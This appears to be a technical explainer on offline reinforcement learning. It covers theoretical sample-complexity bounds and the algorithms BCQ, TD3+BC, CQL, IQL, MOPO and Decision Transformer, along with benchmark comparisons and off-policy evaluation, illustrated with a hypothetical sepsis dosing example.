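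Without the penalties, overestimates along the learned policy's own trajectories can also add to the shortfall. They arise because picking the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose values are overestimated by chance. Jin and colleagues call this component of the shortfall *spurious correlation*. Once the penalties are large enough, all the remaining errors are underestimates, so this component cannot add to the shortfall.

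The theorem allows the recorded actions to come from any source, including clinicians who change their habits as they learn, but it requires that the next state and reward depend only on the recorded state and action. A symptom that doctors saw but did not record would break this condition if it influenced both the dose and the recovery. The penalties must also be valid. Counts give valid penalties when the values are stored in a table, but for a neural network someone has to find a penalty and prove that it is large enough.

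For a single decision, copying the most frequent action is better than pessimism if the best action makes up more than half of the data, but copying fails completely once another action is more common. With a share of 80% and 100 records, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on the expected loss from copying is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, whereas the guarantee for pessimism shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. They prove that no single setting of the pessimism penalty is optimal both when the best action makes up more than half of the data and when it is rarer.

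With two or more states and one decision in each, the conflict disappears. Up to constants and logarithms, the pessimistic learner's expected loss is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. For 100 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 if an expert made all the decisions ($C^*=1$) and 0.11 if $C^*=2$. The learner does not need to know which case it is in.

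### How many records a finite problem needs

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, determined how the required number of records grows. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the batch and then plans pessimistically. With probability above $1 - 12\delta$, the learned policy falls short of the optimal return by at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of trajectories $K$ satisfies

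$$K \;\ge\; \frac{c\,H^3\,S\,C^*\,\ln(KH/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

- $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, each with a reward between 0 and 1.
- $S$ is the number of states.
- $C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy.
- $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall, on the scale of the whole return, which can be as high as $H$.
- $\delta$ sets the accepted probability of failure.
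- $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

Discounted problems without a fixed last step require on the order of $S C^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ individual transitions, up to a logarithmic factor. Here $C^*$ is defined using a single distribution that gives later steps less weight.

Doubling $C^*$ doubles the required number of trajectories (leaving the logarithm aside), and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the required trajectories by eight if $\varepsilon$ stays the same, but only by two if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed share of the largest possible return. The number of actions matters only through $C^*$, since a behaviour policy that spreads its choices over many actions takes the right one less often.

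Li and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can succeed with fewer records, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Some earlier algorithms matched this scaling only once the batch was very large. One of them first needed on the order of $H^9 S C^*$ samples, and $H^9$ is about ten million for a task of six steps.

The formula is a poor guide to the absolute number of trajectories needed. With 750 patient states, six steps, $C^* = 2$ and a shortfall of 0.6, a tenth of the largest return, $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ is 900,000. The constant in the proof is at least 204,800, so the requirement exceeds 180 billion trajectories even before the logarithmic factor is included. Li and colleagues call their constants conservative. In an experiment with a gambling game, they used a penalty constant of 0.05, where the proof requires at least 16. The shortfall fell in proportion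 to $N^{-0.502}$, very close to the predicted $N^{-0.5}$, and the pessimistic method beat the same planning method without penalties, especially when data were scarce. But they drew the samples at random across all state-action pairs and steps, so the experiment supports the predicted rate and provides little evidence about records with systematic gaps.

They also tightened the coefficient. The *clipped* version replaces $d_h^*(s,a)$, the optimal policy's probability of a pair, with $1/S$ whenever that probability exceeds $1/S$. Suppose there are $S = 750$ states and the optimal policy brings half of all patients to one particular pair. For a coefficient of 1, the pair must appear in half of the recorded trajectories under the original definition, but in only 1 of 750 under the clipped one. The bound on $K$ holds for either coefficient.

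In general, nobody can compute $C^*$ from the batch before relying on it. The two worlds in the two-dose example have the same records but different values of $C^*$. Li and colleagues give an example in which every action has some chance of being recorded. The behaviour policy takes one of two actions with probability only $1/K$, and the batch has $K$ trajectories, so the rare action has about a 37% chance of never appearing. $C^*$ equals $K$ if the rare action is the better one and is barely above 1 if it is not. The algorithm does not need $C^*$ to run, but nobody can tell in advance whether the batch is large enough.

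### The price of passive collection

So far the behaviour policy has been whatever it happened to be. Suppose instead that someone may choose it freely, but must fix it before collecting any data and knows nothing about the problem. A hospital might be in this position if an ethics committee had to approve the complete procedure in advance. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* proves that, even with the best such choice, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

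$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps. Chen and Jiang had earlier shown that even the most favourable data distribution is not enough when nothing restricts how the environment behaves. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* adds the exact exponent and a nearly matching upper bound.

The proof uses a combination lock like the one in Park and colleagues' experiment, except that a wrong action leads to a dead end instead of back to the start. One such lock has five states in a row, each with 25 possible actions, and a sixth state as the dead end. In each of the first four states, one action leads to the next state and the other 24 lead to the dead end. In the fifth, one action earns the reward. Only one of the $25^5 = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible sequences of five actions earns the reward.

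A behaviour policy that picks actions at random produces this sequence once in 9,765,625 episodes on average. A batch of that many episodes still has a 37% chance of not containing it. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the batch needs about 29 million episodes.

No other choice is safer when the combination is unknown. A policy that favours some actions must take others less often, and the lock may require those. If the policy takes one action in each state only 1% of the time, the worst lock needs an average of $100^5$ episodes, or ten billion.

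Stitching does not help here. Every episode starts in the first state, so records from the fifth state come only from episodes in which the first four actions were all correct, about one in 390,625. The optimal policy performs the last correct action in every episode, and the random policy does so in one episode out of 9,765,625, so the coefficient $C^*$ is 9,765,625.

An active learner can open the same lock in at most 121 episodes. It tries each action in the first state until one leads to the second state, then begins every later episode with that action and searches for the next one. Each wrong action uses up one episode, and the learner tries at most 24 wrong actions in each of the five states, so it succeeds after at most 120 failures. If it tries the actions in random order, it needs about 61 episodes on average. The passive policy does not use earlier results to choose its actions,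 so 96% of its episodes still begin with actions already shown to be wrong.

The later states are hard to reach. If a simulator could start an episode in any state with any action, repeatedly sampling this lock's 150 state-action pairs would be enough, and in general the number of samples needed would grow only in proportion to the number of pairs. A hospital cannot collect data this way because it cannot place a patient in a chosen state.

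*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* shows that even if the behaviour policy is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best return, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ can take exponentially many episodes. The remaining improvement may depend on a sequence of actions that the behaviour policy almost never performs.

### Why generalisation does not close the gaps

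In the lock example, the states are unrelated to one another. Real methods use regression to carry information between similar states, but this may not remove the need for complete coverage. Suppose the Q-value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state and action, such as blood pressure or dose, so that only the $d$ weights are unknown. A modest number of varied examples would determine the weights if the batch contained the Q-values themselves, but it doesn't, so the learner has to bootstrap.

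*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that the number of records needed to estimate the value of a single given policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the Q-values of every policy are exactly linear in the features and the recorded features vary well in all directions.

An example with one feature shows how errors can grow this way. Trajectories have 20 steps, and at each step the batch contains a state-action pair whose feature equals 1. This pair leads to a state where the policy takes an unobserved action whose feature equals 2. Because Q-values are linear in the feature, that action is worth twice as much as the recorded pair at the same step. If only the last recorded pair can give a reward, the value of the recorded pairs doubles with each step back, and the first is worth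 $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ times the last. The first pair is therefore worth 0 if the last reward averages 0, and 1 if it averages 1/524,288. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, telling these averages apart takes roughly 275 billion records.

More varied data would help here, because a few records of the unobserved actions would remove the difficulty. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about results of this type. The hard problems contain only about $d$ state-action pairs, so they would be easy if the records were spread evenly over those pairs. The result shows that data can cover the features and still be inadequate if it does not cover the pairs.

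Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, rules out that remedy in larger problems. The Q-values are again linear in the features, and the learner gets the best data distribution that anyone could choose in advance for the whole class of problems. It is also given the exact rewards and transition probabilities for the state-action pairs in its data. The amount of data required still grows exponentially with the number of features, $d$. One of the bounds is of the order of $(1/(1-\gamma))^{(d-1)/2}$, which is ten billion for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 11$.

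In a space with many dimensions, any fixed set of directions leaves some direction far from all of them unless the set is enormous. In Zanette's problems, the decisive information lies near such a direction, so several different sets of Q-values fit the whole batch perfectly. An online learner can use its first results to decide where to look next, so it needs exponentially less data.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability without completeness would not be enough even if the batch covered every policy well, making $C$ small. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their problems have only a few actions and a few candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct, but the required number of records still grows with the number of states, which can be as large as we like.

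The construction depends on *over-coverage*, meaning that the batch contains too much. In one version, it includes states that no policy can reach. An online learner would never meet them, but a batch learner cannot tell them from the relevant ones, and the records of these states hide the difference between problems with different best actions. In another version, all the data come from an exploratory policy, but many of the states it visits at some steps cannot occur at others, which produces misleading correlations. Adding records can therefore do harm when the learner has to generalise.

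Stronger assumptions about the environment, especially about how states follow one another, restore the guarantees. Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism works when the batch covers the features along the optimal policy's trajectories, provided that the rewards and transition probabilities, and not just the Q-values, are linear in those features. The shortfall is then on the order of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, up to a logarithm. Chen and Jiang show that a learner does not need completeness if the batch covers every policy and the learner chooses among candidate models of the environment, one of which is correct.

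### What the worst cases leave open

Each of these lower bounds proves that some problem of a given kind is hard, but not that treating sepsis is one of the hard ones. In the combination lock, one wrong action ruins the whole episode, whereas on a ward neighbouring doses often have similar effects and doctors can correct many poor choices a few hours later. If five of the 25 actions worked at each of the five steps, a random policy would find a working sequence on average once in 3,125 episodes, instead of once in 9,765,625. The problem also remains manageable when trajectories are short or there are few states, because the exponent in the passive bound is the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$.

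Li and colleagues give a second bound for their algorithm that adapts to the problem at hand. Once the batch is moderately large, the main part of the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s} d_h^*(s)\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(NH/\delta)}{K\,d_h^b(s,\pi^*(s))}\;\mathrm{Var}\big(V_{h+1}^*\big)}$$

Here $d_h^*(s)$ is the probability that the optimal policy is in state $s$ at step $h$, $N$ is the number of transitions the algorithm uses, and the variance measures how much the value of the next state differs from one patient to the next after the best action. A gap in the records at some state therefore matters little if the optimal policy seldom reaches that state, or if the outcome of the best action there is nearly certain. When outcomes are completely certain, this part is zero, leaving only a smaller remainder. This is similar to the two-dose example, where a single record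 of each pair was enough.

The lower bounds also measure how far a learned policy falls short of the best possible one, while a hospital may be satisfied with an improvement on what its clinicians do now. A pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy that the records cover, whether or not it is optimal.

However, good benchmark results are weak evidence that real batches are easy. When *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2021, almost all the promising results came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. $C^*$ is small for such data, which favours pessimistic algorithms. The paper calls this way of collecting data unrealistic and warns that it steers algorithm development towards methods that depend on such data.

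## How do algorithms keep to what the data support?

Batch algorithms keep to what the data support by restricting which actions the policy may choose, or by giving low values to rarely recorded actions. The pessimistic learners in the previous section used a penalty based on how often an action occurred in a state. Counting works when the states can be listed in a table, but two patients hardly ever have the same values for all 37 measurements, so methods based on neural networks need a substitute for the count.

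### Allowing only recorded actions

After their analysis of extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained* learning as a remedy. In a table, it changes only the maximum in the Q-learning update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the old value. The maximum now covers only the actions that the batch records in the next state. In the two-dose example, the low dose is the only recorded action in the second state, so fluids get the value 5, regardless of the table's value for the high dose. The drug is worth 6, so the learner chooses it.

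If every outcome is certain and the batch consists of whole trajectories, the update is guaranteed to converge to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any state in the batch, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The trajectories must be whole because, if a record broke off after the fluids, the second state would have no recorded actions to take the maximum over. The update can still stitch, so it would find the warehouse robot's 5-minute route.

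The guarantee no longer holds when outcomes are random. The constraint excludes only actions with no records, so in the earlier example of 25 treatments with two records each, it would allow all of them, including the six or so that look perfect by luck.

### BCQ: generate, adjust, choose

When states and actions are continuous, "recorded" has to mean "similar to something recorded". Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the deep version by Fujimoto and colleagues, chooses an action as follows.

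1. A generative model, trained on the batch, proposes $n$ actions that resemble those recorded in similar states.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$, in the direction that raises its estimated value.
3. The policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value.

With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, this is close to behavioural cloning. With a very large $n$ and a $\Phi$ that spans the whole range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Suppose clinicians chose some dose 1% of the time and the model reproduces the recorded actions in their true proportions. That dose has a 10% chance of being among 10 proposals and a 63% chance of being among 100, so $n$ controls how rare an action can be and still have a good chance of being proposed. A large $\Phi$ can defeat the constraint. If doses lay on a continuous scale and $\Phi$ were larger than the distance between the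 low and high doses, the second network could turn one into the other.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and builds its targets from a weighted average of their estimates, with more weight on the lower one. If the estimates are 4 and 8 and the lower one has a weight of 0.75, the average is 5. The estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so this weighting lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

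Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots with four kinds of batch. Three came from the experiments in which DDPG had failed: the final buffer, the concurrent agents and the expert's records. The fourth held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. They used the same settings for all four. BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy on every batch, and its value estimates stayed stable.

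BCQ also beat every other method except on the expert's records, where behavioural cloning did best. On the noisy expert's records, imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly, while BCQ did much better than the noisy expert.

### TD3+BC: adding imitation to the objective

A generative model is one more network to train and tune. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left it out and added an imitation term to TD3, an ordinary off-policy algorithm. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

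$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

The first term rewards actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises distance from the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the two terms the same if the rewards are rescaled.

For example, suppose every recorded action in some state is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Q-values average 100 in size, and the estimated value rises by 10 for each unit of action. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the setting Fujimoto and Gu used, $\lambda$ is 0.025. The best compromise exceeds the recorded action by half of $\lambda$ times the slope, which puts it at 0.325. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves this answer unchanged. But a large enough extrapolation error can overcome the imitation term. If the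 error makes the slope 80 instead of 10, the policy moves to the limit of 1.

The squared distance causes another problem when the records come from clinicians with different habits. If half the clinicians gave no drug and half gave a full dose, the action with the smallest average squared distance from the recorded doses is a half dose, which nobody gave.

In 2021, TD3+BC scored a total of 979 on 15 datasets from D4RL, then the standard collection of test problems. Behavioural cloning scored 595. On each dataset, a score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. Values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 3 made almost no difference, but results on some tasks began to fall when $\alpha$ was 1 or 4.

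Fujimoto and Gu also found a problem they could not solve. The performance of policies trained offline, with their method or others, varied widely from one episode to the next, even when the average was good. It also depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies trained online with TD3 performed far more consistently. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the offline policies were reaching states missing from the data, and questioned whether such methods were ready for safety-critical uses.

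### Conservative Q-learning: lowering the values

Instead of restricting the policy, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the Q-function so that the policy has less reason to leave the data. Their method, known as CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

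where $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target and $\hat\pi_b$ gives each action's share of the records in state $s$. The last term is the ordinary regression error. In the first, the logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest values, whether or not the data contain those actions. Subtracting the average over recorded actions raises the values of actions that occur often.

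In the second state of the two-dose example, suppose the low dose has a value of 5 and the high dose a guessed value of 8. The logarithm is about 8.05, so the bracket is 3.05. Training can shrink the bracket by lowering the high dose's value and raising the low dose's. The regression term keeps the low dose's value near its target of 5, but nothing stops the high dose's value from falling until it no longer affects the target for fluids.

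Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, the average value that CQL assigns to its policy is no higher than the true one. The proof requires the policy to change slowly during training. For simplicity, it also assumes that every action appears in the records, so it does not strictly cover the high dose.

The CQL penalty depends on how common an action is, which can differ from how well the data establish its value. The table shows the values at admission that minimise the CQL formula when each action has a separate entry and the targets are 6 for the drug and 5 for fluids.

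| Share of patients given the drug | $\alpha$ | Value of the drug | Value of fluids | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5.75 | 5.25 | Drug |
| 10% | 1 | 4.23 | 5.20 | Fluids |
| 10% | 0.1 | 5.49 | 5.06 | Drug |

In the second row, CQL rejects the better treatment even if a thousand patients received it and all had the same result. The chosen policy earns 5, slightly less than the 5.1 that these clinicians averaged. A smaller $\alpha$ corrects the mistake. Kumar and colleagues show that the $\alpha$ needed for their lower bound shrinks as records accumulate, but someone still has to choose its value.

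CQL's early results were impressive, particularly on mixed data. On a batch that combined random and expert behaviour for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, it scored 92.5, while behavioural cloning scored 1.3. When trained on 1% of the records, CQL beat REM and QR-DQN in all five Atari games that Agarwal and colleagues had studied in detail, scoring 61.1 in Breakout to REM's 11.0. With 10% of the records, it beat them in three of the five.

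Later tests were less favourable. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the share of random data in two such mixtures and found that CQL did worse as that share grew. We would expect this from the second row of the table, since good actions become rare when random ones dominate. When Fujimoto and Gu ran the published CQL code on their 15 datasets, its total score was 764, lower than TD3+BC's, and it took over four hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC. They also found that CQL performed much worse on many tasks without several adjustments unrelated to its penalty.

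### Implicit Q-learning: never asking about missing actions

Both BCQ and CQL still compute values for actions that may be missing from the data, and then try to limit the damage. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids computing them during training. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, which estimates how good a state is under the better recorded actions, and uses it in place of the maximum. It learns $V$ with an asymmetric squared error called the *expectile loss*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines as

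$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. An error therefore has weight $\tau$ if the action's value is above $V(s)$, and $1-\tau$ if it is below. As *HOFLON* (2025) explains, $\tau = 0.5$ gives the ordinary average over the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best action that the data support.

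At admission in the two-dose example, half the patients received the drug, worth 6, and half received fluids, worth 5. The expectile loss gives $V = 5 + \tau$, or 5.7 at the typical setting of $\tau = 0.7$. In the second state, only the low dose occurs in the data, so $V$ is 5 for every $\tau$, and the high dose never enters the calculation.

The full method trains three functions on recorded tuples alone:

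1. It fits $V(s)$ to the current Q-values with the expectile loss.
2. It fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ with the ordinary squared error.
3. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving each the weight $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$.

The asymmetric loss in step 1 gives more weight to good actions, while the squared error in step 2 averages over the random outcomes that can follow an action. Using the asymmetric loss in both steps would overvalue actions that were followed by lucky outcomes.

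The weights in step 3 make the policy copy better actions more often. With $\beta = 3$ and equal numbers of patients, the policy chooses the drug 95% of the time. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to always taking the best recorded action, and $\beta = 0$ gives plain imitation.

IQL also performs worse when good actions are rare. If only 10% of patients received the drug, $V$ at admission falls to 5.21 at $\tau = 0.7$, so decisions that lead to this state look worse than they are. The policy then gives the drug only 69% of the time. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 increases $V$ to 5.92 but also gives more weight to the highest Q-values, which may be high only because a few patients happened to do well.

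### Learning a model and penalising uncertainty

Another approach is to learn a simulator from the batch and train the policy inside it. The policy can then try any action without harming anyone, but the simulator's response to an unrecorded action is a guess. Training the policy to maximise reward favours actions whose simulated rewards are too high, much as the maximum in Q-learning favours actions whose values are overestimated.

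*MOPO* (2020) reduces this risk with a penalty. It trains several neural networks on the batch to predict the next state and the reward, lets the policy act in this simulated environment, and replaces each predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates how uncertain the prediction is and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. *MOPO* guarantees that the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small, provided that $u$ really bounds the simulator's error. In practice, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes, researchers rely on rules of thumb for $u$, such as how much the networks' predictions vary.

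MOReL, a related method from 2020, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. If the networks' predictions differ by more than the threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large negative reward.

Suppose five networks predict rewards of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 for the high dose. These predictions have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4.2. With $\lambda = 1$ and the standard deviation as $u$, the penalised reward is 3.8, so the policy chooses the drug. But if the networks predict 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9, the penalised reward is 7.3 and the policy chooses the high dose, which is disastrous in world 1. All five networks learned from the same patients, so they may generalise in the same way and agree on a wrong prediction.

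*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes the opposite problem, that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the batch contains it. The approach is still used, though, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with the PPO algorithm for use on real robots.

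### Asking for a return, and getting luck

Decision Transformer, the sequence method from the first section, doesn't use Q-values, so it can't choose an action because its Q-value was overestimated. When the operator specifies a return, it produces the actions that went with similar returns in the records.

This works when outcomes are certain. In the two-dose example, asking for 6 gives the drug. When outcomes are partly random, however, a high return can reflect luck. For a single decision, a model that fits the data perfectly chooses action $a$ with probability

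$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,P(G\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,P(G\mid s,a')}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and $G$ the requested return. Suppose half of all patients received a safe treatment that always gives 6. The other half received a risky one that gives 10 for one patient in five and −5 for the rest, or −2 on average. Everyone who reached 10 had the risky treatment, so a model asked for 10 will always choose it and earn −2 on average. A million more records would only confirm the pattern. A method that learns Q-values averages over the failures too, and picks the safe treatment.

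The operator could ask for 6 instead, but would have to know that 6 is the best achievable average. *Filtered cloning*, which imitates only the trajectories with the highest returns, can fail in the same way. If it kept the 10% of these patients with the best outcomes, it would keep exactly those for whom the risky treatment succeeded.

### Caution adds no information

In the two-dose example, the batch-constrained learner gives everyone the drug in both worlds, because the records do not distinguish one world from the other. This avoids the −10 in world 1 but gives up 4 points per patient in world 2.

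A penalty lowers the estimated value of the high dose, and a constraint rules it out, but neither shows what the dose would do to a patient. The settings of these methods reflect a choice about how much risk to take with unfamiliar actions. Anyone with outside evidence that the high dose works would have to build it into the simulator, the rewards or the constraint.

### What recent benchmarks show

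Researchers have long compared these methods mainly on D4RL. OGBench, a newer test collection with 85 datasets across eight types of environment, tests whether methods can stitch trajectories, plan over long tasks and cope with random outcomes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes OGBench tasks with very poor data or many steps as more challenging. The standard methods that Park and colleagues tested also had trouble with long tasks.

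Some recent methods use more flexible policies. Flow Q-learning (2025) trains one network to turn random noise into realistic actions in many small steps, then trains a second to produce similar actions in a single step and to favor actions with high Q-values. Such a policy can represent two habits among clinicians without averaging them into a half dose. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) combines a similar one-step policy with IQL's value function. A more flexible policy can copy the recorded actions more faithfully, but its choice among them still depends on the estimated values.

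In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argued that published comparisons were misleading because researchers usually tried many settings in the test environment and reported the best result. Their own comparison gave ten methods the same limited number of trial episodes on nine D4RL datasets. No method did well on all nine. ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC with changes such as layer normalisation and separate penalties for the policy and the Q-function, came top on five datasets for at least some number of trials, and IQL did so on four.

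MOPO, MOReL and a third model-based method, COMBO, did worse than behavioural cloning on every dataset that did not involve walking or running robots. Their developers had originally tested them only on such robots. Jackson and colleagues trained a policy with ReBRAC's procedure inside MOPO's simulator. This hybrid beat the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three, so the simulator was probably not the only weakness.

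They also replaced the imitation term in ReBRAC with IQL's weighted imitation. The resulting method, TD3-AWR, did better than ReBRAC at every number of trials on six of the nine datasets and worse on one. It did better than IQL at every number of trials on seven. Imitating good actions more than bad ones seems to help even when the policy is also trained directly to choose actions with high Q-values.

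### Does learning values beat imitation?

Imitation did surprisingly well in the largest comparison so far. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies using ten methods on 114 datasets, with up to 200 settings per method on each dataset. On continuous control tasks, such as moving simulated robots, the best method overall was ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions and ignores rewards. On Atari, filtered cloning came first and plain behavioural cloning second.

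The ranking changed with the kind of task and the source of the data:

| Data | Leading method | Learns values? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control, overall | ACT | No |
| Human demonstrations | ACT | No |
| Behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning | IQL | Yes |
| Scripted behaviour | BCQ | Yes |
| Data from cloned policies | Decision Transformer | No |
| Atari, overall | Filtered cloning | No |

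CQL came last overall in continuous control but third on Atari, well ahead of BCQ. Omi and colleagues checked whether their version of CQL had caused the poor result, but the original code did about equally well on the tasks they could compare.

The Atari result is compatible with the successes of value learning on Agarwal and colleagues' records. Omi and colleagues used 100,000 states per game, a tiny fraction of what those records held. Plentiful data of mixed quality contain both poor decisions to avoid and enough examples for a learner to recognise them. Omi and colleagues also did not run IQL or ReBRAC on Atari.

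Omi and colleagues give a policy a score of 1 if it matches the average return of the trajectories in its dataset. In a test with six methods and 25 environments, even fully tuned policies typically scored 0.93. When skilled agents produced the data, there may be little room to score above 1, and imitation is hard to beat. These results are weaker evidence about records full of avoidable mistakes, which are the main reason to learn values.

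Tuning greatly affected the results. In the same test, the default settings of a popular software library scored 0.47. Settings that had worked well in other environments raised this to 0.70, about half of the gain from full tuning. In 92% of the study's combinations of method and dataset, changing the settings altered the score more than changing the random seed did. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 trials of different settings achieved most of the improvement in continuous control. But they measured each policy's score by running it for 100 episodes in the environment, and a hospital could not choose its settings that way.

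The choice of datasets can also affect which method appears to win. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of ten from their 57 continuous control datasets, a method other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of the sets. With sets of 20, this happened about 15% of the time. Many published comparisons use 20 or fewer datasets, so a narrow lead for a new method is weak evidence that it will do better elsewhere.

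Omi and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to choose a method from features of the dataset, and it did somewhat better than the overall ranking. The most informative features were the source of the data and the average episode length. For types of environment the model had not seen, its three suggestions included the best method for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for the top three of the overall ranking. All of this evidence comes from simulated tasks and games, where researchers could run each policy to measure its performance.

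## How can a policy be judged before anyone tries it?

Researchers can use the batch to estimate the return of an untried policy, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. It works well when the people in the records often made the decisions the new policy would make. When they rarely did, the estimate depends on a few trajectories or on guesses about the missing ones.

### Why a held-out test set is not enough

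To test a program that predicts pneumonia from X-rays, researchers set aside some X-rays with known diagnoses and count how often the program is right. The diagnosis stays the same whatever the program predicts.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the returns in held-out patient records cannot be used to score a new policy, because the policy may choose different actions in the same states, and those actions could lead to different outcomes. The average of those returns measures how well the clinicians did, so it is the same for every policy being tested. Counting how often a policy agrees with the clinicians doesn't help either, because this would penalize a policy for avoiding their mistakes.

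*Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Bannon, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to estimating the effect of a treatment without a randomised trial. That also requires knowing what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. The usual methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which medical records often do not. These methods also assume *overlap*, which in off-policy evaluation means that in every state the new policy would reach, the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action the new policy would take.

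### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would produce more often. Let $\pi$ be the new policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy and $d_0$ the distribution of starting states. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ decisions under $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The probability under $\pi_b$ has the same form. When we divide one by the other, the starting distribution and the unknown transition probabilities cancel:

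$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

The expected return of the new policy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] = \sum_\tau P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho\,G]$$

and we can estimate it by averaging $\rho_i G_i$ over the $n$ recorded trajectories. The derivation needs overlap, because it divides by $P_{\pi_b}(\tau)$.

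In the two-dose example, half the patients received the drug. To evaluate the policy that gives everyone the drug, we weight those patients by $1/0.5 = 2$ and the others by 0. The average is $(2 \times 6 + 0)/2 = 6$, which is correct.

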